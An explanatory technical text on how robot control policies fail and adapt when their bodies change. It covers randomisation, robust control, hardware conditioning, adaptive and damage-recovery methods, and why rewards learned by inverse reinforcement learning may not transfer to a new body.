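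The same difficulty arises with *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). These large networks learn first from images and text, then from robot data, to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available VLAs on three robots absent from its own model's training data: a Franka with an unfamiliar gripper and camera position, a six-jointed YAM arm and a seven-jointed Kinova arm. Each robot had two tasks, with 20 attempts at each. All five VLAs scored zero, even though many of them had been trained on data from several kinds of robot.

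Four of these zeros show little about changing robots, because those models also achieved almost nothing on a familiar robot. The informative case is π0.5-DROID, which did well on the robot setup for which its developers had fine-tuned it and then failed on all three new ones. (Zero successes in 40 attempts per robot is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent.)

Zha and colleagues' model, LAP-3B, averaged a success rate of over 50 per cent on the three new robots. During training, part of it learns to describe movements in words, such as "move left 5 cm". A comparison model with the same architecture and training data, but a different way of representing movements, achieved about half that rate. Much of the failure therefore depends on how a model represents movements, not just on the robot's mechanics. The developers ran these tests on their own method, using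 only single arms and fairly simple tasks.

### Separating a worse policy from a less capable body

Part of a drop in reward may be unavoidable, because the changed body can do less. To measure that part, researchers can train an oracle policy on the true reward at each value of the changed parameter and plot its return alongside the unmodified policy's. The oracle's curve shows what the body can still do, and a better policy could recover the gap between the two curves.

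The two-legged robot from the earlier example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its old policy keeps sending both legs a command of 0.8 while one leg weakens. The last column uses ODRL's normalised score, which sets a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100:

score = 100 × (policy's return − random return) / (expert's return − random return)

Here the expert is the oracle, and the random policy picks each command uniformly between −1 and 1. The random policy's average speed is zero and its effort penalty is a third of a point, so its reward is −0.33 at every leg strength.

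| Remaining strength of the weak leg | Reward as a share of the original | Reward as a share of the oracle's | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 75% | 75% | 96% | 98 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 89 |
| 25% | 25% | 47% | 73 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 51 |

At half strength, the policy still achieves 80 per cent of the return possible on that body, although its raw return has fallen by half. With a dead leg, its return is zero and the oracle's is 0.32, yet its normalised score is 51 because a random policy's return is negative. A study that reports only normalised scores can therefore make a useless policy look half competent. Ratios to the oracle, in turn, become meaningless when returns are close to zero or negative. The safest choice is to publish the returns of all three policies at each value.

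A full curve also shows how performance changes before the breaking point. Two robots might both fall under a load of 10 kilograms, even though one slows down from the first kilogram and the other walks normally until it falls. The kind of limit that Xie and colleagues report would be the same for both.

Without an oracle, any policy that does better on the changed body still shows that the body is capable of more. Xie and colleagues trained another policy with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and it handled 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the real robot. The hardware therefore did not cause the unprepared policy to fail just above 17 milliseconds. Likewise, the UR5e's 96 per cent at stacking shows that the arm itself did not limit it to 36 per cent with direct commands. No such comparison exists for simulated loads well above 20 kilograms, so either the policy or the motors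 could be the cause of failure there.

An oracle is also a useful baseline only if it was trained well. On ODRL's altered robot hands, soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, had learned nothing useful after five million steps, so Lyu and colleagues had to collect their expert data with a different algorithm. If they had used soft actor-critic as the oracle, an unmodified policy could have appeared to lose no performance.

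## How can a policy be trained to cope with changes in its body?

Engineers can train a policy in advance on many simulated bodies, or they can let the robot search for a new behaviour after something has broken. Dynamics randomisation and robust control train a single policy that must work on every body. The other approaches adapt the robot's behaviour to the body it has. Depending on the approach, the robot identifies that body from a description, from its own recent movements, or by trying things out after the damage.

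### One compromise or several behaviours

In the two-leg example, the best command for the first leg is 0.8 when the robot is intact but about 0.005 when that leg keeps 1/150 of its strength, so no single pair of commands is best in both cases. The best command for the second leg is 0.8 in both, so the table varies only the first command.

| Strategy | Command to first leg | Intact robot earns | Damaged robot earns |
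|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the intact robot | 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.004 |
| Best average over the two bodies | 0.40 | 0.561 | 0.241 |
| Best worst case | 0.005 | 0.324 | 0.320 |
| Separate command for each body | 0.8 or 0.005 | 0.640 | 0.320 |

A command u to the first leg adds 0.8ku − ½u² to the reward, where k is the leg's remaining strength. If both bodies are equally likely, k averages about 0.5, and the average reward is highest at u = 0.40. On either body, this command earns 0.079 less than the best command for that body.

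The best average command also depends on how common the damage is. If only one robot in a hundred has the weak leg, the best average command is 0.79, and the damaged robot earns about 0.01, hardly more than it would with no preparation.

Changing behaviour avoids the compromise, but only if the robot can tell which body it has. If it sends 0.8 to both legs, one step is enough to reveal the fault, because it moves at a speed of 1.28 when intact and 0.64 when damaged. If it sends the first leg only 0.005, the speeds are 0.644 and 0.640. Sensor noise could easily hide that difference, so the robot might never discover that the leg works.

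Real policies also respond to the robot's posture, but one snapshot of it seldom shows why a leg is sagging.

### Averaging over many bodies

Dynamics randomisation draws new simulator settings μ (masses, damping, motor gains and so on) for each training episode from a distribution ρ chosen by the designers. It then maximises the average return:

max over π of E_{μ∼ρ} [ E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | π, μ ] ]

At test time, the policy needs only its ordinary sensor readings.

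Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a seven-jointed Fetch arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 settings, including the mass of each link of the arm (from a quarter of normal to four times normal), joint damping (from a fifth of normal to 20 times normal), the puck's friction, the sensor noise and the interval between commands. Their main policy was *recurrent*, meaning that it carried an internal memory from step to step, from which it could infer how the arm was currently responding.

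| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, recurrent | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, sees the last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly mattered on the real arm, since the policy trained without it never succeeded. The benefit of memory is less certain, because the gap between the recurrent policy (25 successes in 28 trials) and the memoryless one (8 in 12) could be due to chance.

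Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, and the recurrent policy succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, compared with 89 per cent without the packet. This is good evidence of robustness to changes in contact, but the packet changed the puck, not the arm. Training had varied the puck's friction over a fifty-fold range, but none of the randomised settings represented a soft, lumpy base.

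In another experiment, keeping the link masses fixed during training lowered success on the real arm to 64 per cent, and keeping the interval between commands fixed lowered it to 29 per cent. Like the Laikago, the Fetch arm has a controller at each joint, which compensates better for extra mass than for delay.

Policies trained this way are often too cautious. Randomisation reduced the Laikago's top trotting speed, as described earlier, and a wider range usually requires a more conservative gait. But if the range is too narrow, the robot's body may change in a way the policy can't handle, and designers have to choose ρ before they know what will break.

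### Preparing for the worst body

Robust control replaces the average with a minimum. Given a set 𝒯 of possible dynamics, it looks for

max over π of min over T in 𝒯 of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | π, T ]

This is the *maximin* objective. The policy again needs no information about its body at test time. If the true dynamics belong to the set, its expected return cannot fall below the value of this expression. Dynamics randomisation gives no such guarantee, because a policy can achieve a high average return while failing completely on a rare body.

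This guarantee can lower the return of an intact robot, as in the earlier choice between running and walking. Running has a return of 200 on an intact robot but 67 on one that falls on 2 per cent of its running steps, and walking has a return of 100 on both. If 𝒯 contains both robots, the maximin policy walks, which halves the intact robot's return. If 99 robots in 100 are intact, running averages about 199, so dynamics randomisation would produce a policy that runs.

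The maximin policy for the two-leg robot almost stops using the first leg, even when the leg is healthy, because the worst case is always the body on which that leg is useless. This behaviour comes from judging policies by their return alone. If the objective were to minimise the largest shortfall in return from the best policy for each body, the robot would send 0.40 to the first leg, the same command that maximises the average return over two equally likely bodies.

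*Robust Markov decision processes* extend the maximin idea to long tasks. The usual theory lets the worst case differ for each state and action, which leads to a modified Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over T in 𝒯(s,a) of Σ T(s'|s,a) · ( r(s,a,s') + γV(s') )

This makes the problem much easier to solve, but the solution more pessimistic. The calculation allows a knee to be weak whenever the robot leans left and healthy whenever it leans right, although no actual knee behaves like that. The resulting policy guards against combinations of faults that cannot occur in any single body.

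In practice, researchers often approximate the minimum, for example by training a second network to disturb the robot. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) instead trained one policy to perform the task and another, the protective policy, to keep the robot from falling. A third network estimates how safe the robot will be if it follows the task policy for one more step and the protective policy after that. The robot switches to the protective policy when this estimate is low and back again when it is high. On a new body, it starts with the protective policy alone and gradually relaxes the switching thresholds, accepting at most two falls.

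The switching method was tested in simulation on the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. Training had varied the robot's mass and maximum motor torque. The test added a flight of shallow steps and a limit on motor power, which makes the motors weaker the faster they turn. Neither had occurred in training. Randomisation alone scored 475, and the switching method, which limited the robot to two falls, scored 1,282. A search that allowed more falls scored 1,616, but the robot fell about ten times while the thresholds were being adjusted. The two-fall limit therefore reduced the attainable score by about a fifth.

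Yu and colleagues also compared the task policy and the protective policy on new dynamics. A simulated two-legged walker stayed up for 97 per cent of the maximum episode length with the protective policy, against 17 per cent with the task policy. The protective policy finds stable postures, such as standing upright, that depend little on the details of the body but do not move the robot forward.

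### Giving the policy a description of its body

A *hardware-conditioned policy* π(a|s,h) chooses an action a based on the state s and a description h of the body. Training still maximises the average return over many bodies, but a single network can behave differently on each. Someone has to supply h at test time.

Chen, Murali and Gupta (2018), in *Hardware Conditioned Policies for Multi-Robot Transfer Learning*, designed nine types of simulated arm with five, six or seven joints. They described each arm by the position and orientation of each joint relative to the previous one, using six numbers per pair of joints. The policy commands torques directly, without a separate controller at each joint, so it depends more on the body than the Fetch arm's policy does. They trained the policy on 140 variants of each of eight types and tested it on the ninth.

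On a six-jointed type of arm it had not trained on, the policy reached a target in 92.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.2 per cent for a policy without the description. The comparison policy succeeded at most 2.5 per cent of the time even on the types it had trained on. It had therefore failed to learn the task for a mixture of arms, so its 0.2 per cent is weak evidence about transfer. The policy with the description inserted a peg into a hole 92.2 per cent of the time when the hole's position was fixed, but only 4.1 per cent of the time when the position varied.

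On a real seven-jointed Sawyer arm, the policy reached 15 of 20 targets, though its movements were jerky. The training set included simulated seven-jointed arms based on the Sawyer, so this tested the move from simulation to hardware more than the ability to cope with a new kind of body.

#### When knowing the dynamics helps

This description covers the arm's geometry but not its dynamics, such as link masses, friction and damping. Chen and colleagues tested whether including the dynamics would also help. They trained three policies on seven-jointed arms that differed only in dynamics. One policy was given the true values, another a list of random numbers of the same length, and the third nothing extra. The policy with nothing extra succeeded almost every time at both reaching and peg insertion. Both the true values and the random numbers slowed learning, presumably because the network had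 to learn to ignore them.

A policy trained on arms with joint damping of up to 2 still inserted the peg every time on arms with damping of up to 30. Its success rate fell to 85 per cent for damping between 30 and 40 and to 47 per cent between 40 and 50, where the motors were probably too weak to move some of the joints. The arm also took longer to insert the peg as damping increased.

Two features of these tasks probably explain why the policy could ignore the dynamics. The arm's base is fixed, so a mistaken torque cannot make the arm fall, and only the final position counts, so the policy can correct an error a moment later. The dynamics parameters also never disabled a joint. A locked joint changes the arm's geometry as well, making a seven-joint arm move like one with six.

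A walking robot that has lost a leg may fall before it can correct a bad push, and its remaining legs have to support the body in a different order. Chen and colleagues found that, for a simulated one-legged hopper, a policy given the masses, friction and damping scored much higher than one given only the geometry. They got similar results without measuring any of these quantities, by learning a list of 32 numbers for each of 1,000 hoppers during training. However, a new hopper has no such list until it has practised.

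#### Training on hundreds of bodies

In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), researchers at the University of California San Diego and elsewhere extended hardware conditioning to about a thousand simulated humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots. They varied limb sizes, joint limits and the number of knees per leg. Training a separate expert policy for each body took five days on 160 graphics processors. They then trained one network to imitate all the experts, giving it a description of every joint.

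Training on more bodies improved performance on bodies the network had not seen. For quadrupeds and six-legged robots, the gains levelled off at about 100 bodies, while humanoids kept improving up to the largest number tested. This suggests that extra bodies help most when the robot is hard to balance.

The best policy, trained on 817 bodies, also controlled a real Unitree Go2 quadruped, which was not among them. With the range of its right rear knee cut by 20 per cent, the robot walked with a stable limp indoors and on gravel. Joint limits had varied in training, so this general kind of change was not new to the policy. The reduced knee range is also a much milder fault than a dead motor.

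Hardware conditioning is weak because it relies on an accurate description of the robot. When a part breaks, a description of the intact robot becomes wrong, and the policy chooses actions suited to the undamaged body. Someone has to notice, identify and measure the fault before the policy can account for it.

### Inferring the body from recent movement

An adaptive policy infers its current dynamics from the difference between the movements it commanded and the movements that followed. *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trains such a policy in two stages.

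In the first stage, a simulated A1 learns to walk with access to 17 values: the mass and position of its load, the strength of each of its 12 motors, the friction of the ground and the local terrain height. An encoder network compresses these values into eight numbers, z, and the walking policy receives z and the robot's state. Reinforcement learning trains both networks to maximise the average return.

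In the second stage, another network learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator knows the true z, so this is ordinary supervised learning that minimises

‖ẑ − z‖²

where ẑ is the estimate. The robot walks using its own estimates while it gathers this training data. Otherwise the network would see only smooth walking and would have no experience of the stumbles that its mistakes cause. On the real robot, the estimate is updated ten times a second, and the policy chooses target joint angles 100 times a second.

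The estimate does not have to identify the cause of a problem. A heavy load and weak motors can make a leg sag in the same way, and if the remedy is also the same, z can be the same for both. This helps explain why Kumar and colleagues got worse results when a network estimated the 17 facts themselves.

| Policy on the simulated A1 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Given the true values, in compressed form | 76.2% |
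| Estimates the compressed values | 73.5% |
| Dynamics randomisation, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 facts directly | 56.5% |

Rapid adaptation achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement over randomisation that perfect knowledge would have brought. The test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges, and conditions changed about once a second, which favours a method that adapts in half a second. A permanent fault would give slower methods more time to adapt.

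The gap between 62.4 and 76.2 per cent also shows that walking can benefit from information that did not help with reaching and peg insertion, although some of the 17 facts are about the ground rather than the robot.

The policy was trained with loads of up to 6 kilograms, but the real A1 carried 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate. With the estimates switched off, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward under loads above 8 kilograms. This comparison shows that the policy relied on its estimates, but not that adaptation works better than randomisation on hardware, because the policy had been trained to use an estimate. Kumar and colleagues also trained a policy with randomisation alone, but they tested it only in simulation to avoid damaging the robot.

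A load is also a relatively easy change. The Laikago carried 10 kilograms without any preparation. RMA's training varied motor strength by only 10 per cent either way, so we cannot tell from these results how the method would handle a dead motor.

#### Longer memory and harder faults

Half a second may be too short to identify a very unfamiliar body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of the robotics company Skild AI therefore gave a single policy a memory of up to 18 seconds. They trained it on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, without specifying which body it was controlling.

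The policy also keeps its memory after a fall. In training, the robot gets a random amount of time to make as many attempts as it can before a final one, and the objective is the total discounted return over all attempts. A fall in the first attempt can therefore be worthwhile if the policy learns something from it that improves later attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulations of ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on. The score measures the distance travelled towards a goal, with a maximum of 1.

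| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate expert for each robot | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 |
| Told the robot's geometry, short memory | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network trained in the same way | 0.37 |

The policy that was given the geometry did about as well as LocoFormer on several robots, including the A1. Three of the ten robots account for about four fifths of the gap between the two policies' averages, and the largest difference was on TRON1, a biped without ankles. The recurrent network scored low despite varied training and a memory, which shows that the design of the memory matters too.

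Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a physical quadruped robot, and the same policy switched to walking on the other three legs. They state that training did not include this fault, which makes it one of the clearer examples of adaptation beyond the training range. However, they present it as a demonstration and not as a measured success rate. A locked knee also makes the leg rigid, whereas the disabled ant's legs are nearly limp. In other demonstrations, a wheeled robot began to walk when its wheels locked, and the policy adapted to stilts that lengthened the robot's legs.

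Methods that rely on history fail when the robot falls before it has gathered enough evidence, or when its body is unlike any in training. Keeping memory across falls helps with the first problem if the robot can survive a fall and get up again. It helps less with the second, because the network has only learned to interpret the kinds of evidence its training bodies produced.

### Searching for a new behaviour after the damage

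In damage recovery, the robot does part of its learning after the fault has occurred. It tries out behaviours on its damaged body to find the one that performs best. It needs a way to measure how well each attempt went, but it does not need a diagnosis of the fault.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, tested this on a real six-legged robot with 18 motors. Before damaging the robot, they used a simulation of it intact to build a map of different ways to walk. The map classifies gaits by the fraction of time each foot spends on the ground, in steps of a quarter, and keeps the fastest gait found for each combination. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the finished map contained about 13,000 gaits. Building one map took about two weeks on a multi-core computer.

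When the robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its actual speed with an onboard camera. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then corrects the predictions for similar gaits:

predicted speed of x = simulated speed of x + kᵀK⁻¹(measured speeds − simulated speeds)

The vector k contains the similarities between gait x and each gait the robot has tried, and the matrix K contains the similarities among the tried gaits. If the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for the first gait but the robot reaches only 0.05, the prediction for a gait with a similarity of 0.8 to the first falls by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, ignoring measurement noise. The prediction for a completely different gait stays the same. One failure can thus rule out a whole family of similar gaits. The robot chooses its next trial based on both the predicted speed of each gait and the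 uncertainty of that prediction. It stops once a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

| Condition of the real robot | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

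Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments for each condition. With damage, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight trials. None of the faults appeared in the simulation that produced the map, so the results are strong evidence of recovery from unforeseen damage on real hardware. The unpowered leg is also similar to the ant's disabled legs.

The standard gait in the table is hand-designed, with the legs moving in two groups of three, so the comparison does not show how well a randomised or adaptive policy would have done. The damaged robot reached between 53 and 75 per cent of the speed that the search achieved on the intact robot. Without an oracle for each damaged body, we cannot tell how much of the remaining loss was unavoidable.

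The method works because the map already contains gaits that barely use a given leg. When the robot lost its middle left leg, the best remaining gaits were those that had kept that foot off the ground most of the time. In the two-leg example, this is like storing the commands (0, 0.8) in advance, even though they are far from optimal on the intact robot. A map of only the fastest gaits overall might have contained nothing suitable.

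#### The cost of trying things out

In *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers in a handful of trials*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018) argue that adaptation is usually useful only if it takes no more than a few minutes or about a dozen trials. One of their examples is a humanoid that falls, damages its knee and has to learn to limp. The six-legged robot met this standard, but it can keep several feet on the ground, so a bad gait usually just makes it slow, whereas a humanoid could fall in each of eight trials.

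Kumar and colleagues similarly object that even three to five minutes of walking data may be impractical to collect, because a robot without a suitable policy will keep falling and may damage itself further. Their method avoids this by preparing the response in simulation, but it depends on the simulation having included a similar fault.

A robot can also combine the two approaches. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) notes that a damaged robot may perform poorly during the first trials of a search, and proposes that it already be using a gait that works reasonably well with or without damage. This gait maximises expected performance over possible faults, not worst-case performance. The researchers tested it on a six-legged robot with shortened or missing legs, first in simulation and then on hardware, where they limited the damage to the two rear legs. Such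 a gait would make an intact robot slightly slower but help it perform better immediately after an accident, so its value depends on how often the robot breaks and how much its performance matters just afterwards.

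## Why can a reward learned on one body fail on another?

Engineers can also respond to damage by training a new policy with a reward inferred from demonstrations on the old body. That reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still fail on the new body, because it may encode how the old body moved as well as what the expert was trying to achieve.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

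*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that infinitely many rewards may be consistent with one observed policy. The simplest assigns the same value to every action in every state. Every policy then has the same return, so all policies, including the expert's, are optimal.

Entropy regularisation rules out a constant reward as the explanation for an expert that favours some actions. If the reward is constant, only randomness is left to maximise, so the optimal policy picks every action equally often. Entropy regularisation also fixes the reward's scale, because doubling a reward makes the optimal policy less random.

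Some ambiguity remains even if we know the expert's policy exactly. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward r(s,a) consists of 64 numbers, but a policy has only 48 free numbers because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves 16 numbers undetermined, one per state. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) cites several proofs that this freedom is exactly potential shaping.

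### Why potential shaping preserves the optimal policy

A potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Designers add such terms to speed up learning. If Φ increases toward a goal, the robot gets a bonus for approaching the goal and loses roughly the same amount by moving away.

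The proof adds up the extra terms over an episode:

Σ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The robot cannot change where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. (If an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over, so Φ should be zero in final states.)

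The same sum, started from any state s, shows that Q(s,a) falls by Φ(s) for every action. An entropy-regularised policy is therefore also unchanged, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The argument holds for any T, and so on every body, provided that s' is the state that actually follows.

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping is the only change to a reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, that is certain to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

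### How the old body gets into the reward

Many IRL methods learn a reward that depends only on the state and action. On a deterministic body the next state is T(s,a), so such a reward can include shaping in the form

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s)

On the source body, this is ordinary potential shaping. But the formula contains T, which stays in the reward when the body changes. On a target body with dynamics T', correct shaping would use Φ(T'(s,a)). The learned reward therefore equals a correctly shaped reward plus an error:

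e(s,a) = γ ( Φ(T(s,a)) − Φ(T'(s,a)) )

The error is positive for commands that used to lead to states with higher potential than they do now. For example, if Φ is high when the ant is moving fast, commanding a disabled front leg to push still earns a bonus, because that command used to make the ant move faster.

If the error is the same for all actions in all states, it usually does no harm. If its magnitude never exceeds δ, the policy trained with r̂ has a return at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best attainable. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 2. A mild change of body may produce only small errors, but there is no general limit on δ, because the potentials can be arbitrarily large. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a state-action reward must be known up to a constant to generalise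 to new dynamics, and that knowing it up to potential shaping is not enough.

#### The advantage function

The extreme case uses V(s), the value of acting optimally from state s, as the potential. The shaped reward is then the *advantage*:

A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(T(s,a)) − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Without entropy regularisation, the best action has an advantage of zero, and worse actions have negative advantages. A policy that repeats the old actions therefore earns zero reward on any body, which is the most any policy can earn. A robot with a dead leg that learns from this reward will try to use the leg as before.

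Entropy regularisation leads to the same result. The advantage is then the logarithm of the probability that the old policy gives to the action. The new policy's total score, including its entropy bonus, equals the negative of a measure of how far its choices are from the old policy's, so it scores highest by copying them. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward, and the simplest version of their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if IRL considers only rewards that are logarithms of a policy's probabilities, it is equivalent to *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations.

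The two-leg robot shows what such a reward looks like. Its best commands on the intact body, (0.8, 0.8), earn 0.64. Subtracting 0.64 from its true reward and rearranging gives

A(u₁, u₂) = −½(u₁ − 0.8)² − ½(u₂ − 0.8)²

This reward only penalizes departures from the old commands. If the first leg keeps 1/150 of its strength, the learned reward is still highest at (0.8, 0.8), although using those commands now means forgoing nearly all of the attainable reward. The learned reward depends on the old body through the speed term, not through a potential. Any outcome written as a function of the command includes the dynamics that connected the two.

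### The three-state example

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an undiscounted example that has three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A or B, the only move is back to S.

| Move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a from S | 0 | +1 |
| Action b from S | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

The learned reward arrives one step earlier than the true one. This is potential shaping with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. For example, going to A earns 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and returning earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Under both rewards, the best policy always chooses action a and earns +1 every two steps.

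If the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the learned reward still gives +1 for a, so the agent keeps choosing a and now keeps visiting B. Over 100 steps it collects +50 of the learned reward but −50 of the true reward, whereas choosing b would have collected +50 of the true reward. The failure doesn't show in the training scores, because the learned return is as high as it was on the original dynamics.

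If the learned reward had used the potential of the state that actually followed, the reward for action a would now be Φ(B) − Φ(S) = −1, and the agent would switch to b. The shaping is therefore harmless. The reward fails because it is computed from the state each action would have led to under the old dynamics.

### Rewards that work on every body

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward r' *disentangled* with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics if r' and r give the same optimal policy under all dynamics in the set. Even a tiny difference between the policies violates this standard. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a looser one. They call a reward *ε-transferable* if, under any dynamics in the set, the policy it produces falls at most ε short of the optimal true return, including the entropy bonus.

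Fu and colleagues propose learning a reward that depends only on the current state. Such a reward cannot favour an action directly, so it cannot simply reward copying the expert, but it can still be ambiguous. Suppose a robot can only alternate between two states. Adding 1 to the reward in the first state and subtracting 1/γ in the second cancels out over each cycle, so the change does not affect the robot's behaviour. But if a new body can stay in one state, the altered reward may make it stay in the wrong one.

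#### The decomposability condition

To exclude such cases, Fu and colleagues require the source dynamics to be *decomposable*, meaning that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to each of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The alternating robot fails this condition because neither of its states can lead to both. The three-state example also fails because, although S can lead to both A and B, no state can lead to both S and A. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a robot on a checkerboard that must move to an adjacent square at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other color, so no white square is ever linked to a black one. If the robot can also stay where it is, all the squares are linked.

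It is unclear whether simulated robots meet the condition. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments do, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard MuJoCo tasks do. A walking ant cannot stay in the same state, because the state includes its posture and movement, so the links would have to come from different commands that lead to slightly different states.

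#### What the two theorems claim

Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, and that IRL finds another state-only reward r'(s) that gives the same optimal policy on a source body with decomposable dynamics. Under these assumptions, r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, so one source body would be enough to learn a reward that works on every body.

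The proof compares action values. Because the two policies match, these values can differ only by an amount f(s) for each state. Putting this into the Bellman equation gives

r'(s) = r(s) − f(s) + γ E[f(s') | s,a]

where E is the average over the states that might follow action a. This is potential shaping with f as the potential. All the other terms depend only on the state, so the average of f over the next state must be the same for every action.

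On a deterministic body, each action leads to exactly one state, so f must be equal at all states that can follow s. Linked states therefore have equal values of f. If all states are linked, f is some constant c, and

r'(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c

The learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant, which does not affect the ranking of policies as long as episodes don't end early.

Conversely, Theorem 5.2 states that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues support this with the three-state example, but the example shows only that one action-dependent reward fails. A more general argument uses a body on which commands have no effect. If the true reward depends only on the state, all actions are equally good on this body. A disentangled r'(s,a) must also make them equally good, so it must have the same value for every action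 in a given state.

Their theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but it is false for them. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on s', yet Ng and colleagues' result implies that it gives the right policy on every body. *f-IRL* repeats the theorem in the same form.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

#### Effort penalties

Theorem 5.1 does not apply when the true reward depends on the action. The reward for Gymnasium's ant depends on the action because it includes an effort penalty, which a state-only reward cannot represent directly.

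In the two-leg example, a state-only reward could encourage speed but not penalize effort. With each command capped at 1, the robot would then always send (1, 1).

| Remaining strength of first leg | Speed-only policy truly earns | Best policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1/150 | −0.19 | 0.32 |

A flaw in the learned reward that has little effect on the source body can have a serious effect on the target body. Ignoring effort reduces the intact robot's reward by only 6 per cent of what is attainable, but it leaves the damaged robot with less reward than it would get by standing still.

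Restricting a reward to the state gives it a better chance of transferring to another body, but it can also make imitation worse on the original one. When Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on unaltered robots, the state-only version scored 1,089 on the ant and the state-action version scored 1,239. On the half-cheetah, the scores were 892 and 1,840, respectively. Effort penalties may account for some of this difference, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

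#### Episodes that end early

Adding a constant to the reward at every step matters if the robot can end the episode by falling. An example is the earlier robot that earns 2 per step for running and 1 for walking, and that should walk once damage makes it fall on 2 per cent of its running steps.

Suppose IRL recovers these rewards minus 1, so running earns a reward of 1 and walking earns 0. The best policy is unchanged on the intact body, which never falls. On the damaged body, running is now worth about 34 and walking is worth 0, so the robot runs. The robot loses less reward by falling than it should, because the reward after a fall is still 0 while every other reward has dropped by 1.

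The ant's episodes can also end early, so the same problem can arise there. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL cannot learn a reward for the state after an episode ends. The constant could therefore affect how strongly training pushes a new policy to avoid falling.

#### Random transitions

Fu and colleagues state Theorem 5.1 without assuming deterministic dynamics, but their proof needs that assumption. They infer from equal averages of f that f has the same value at all possible next states. When transitions are random, the averages can be equal even if the values differ.

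Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a counterexample, although they use it to make a different point. The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Whatever the agent does, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

The two states are linked because state 0 can lead to either of them. The actions make no difference, so the entropy-regularised policy chooses each action half the time. The policy stays the same if the reward is reversed, so that state 1 gives a reward of −1. The reversed reward meets every condition of Theorem 5.1, because it depends only on the state and produces the right policy on decomposable dynamics, but it is not the true reward plus a constant.

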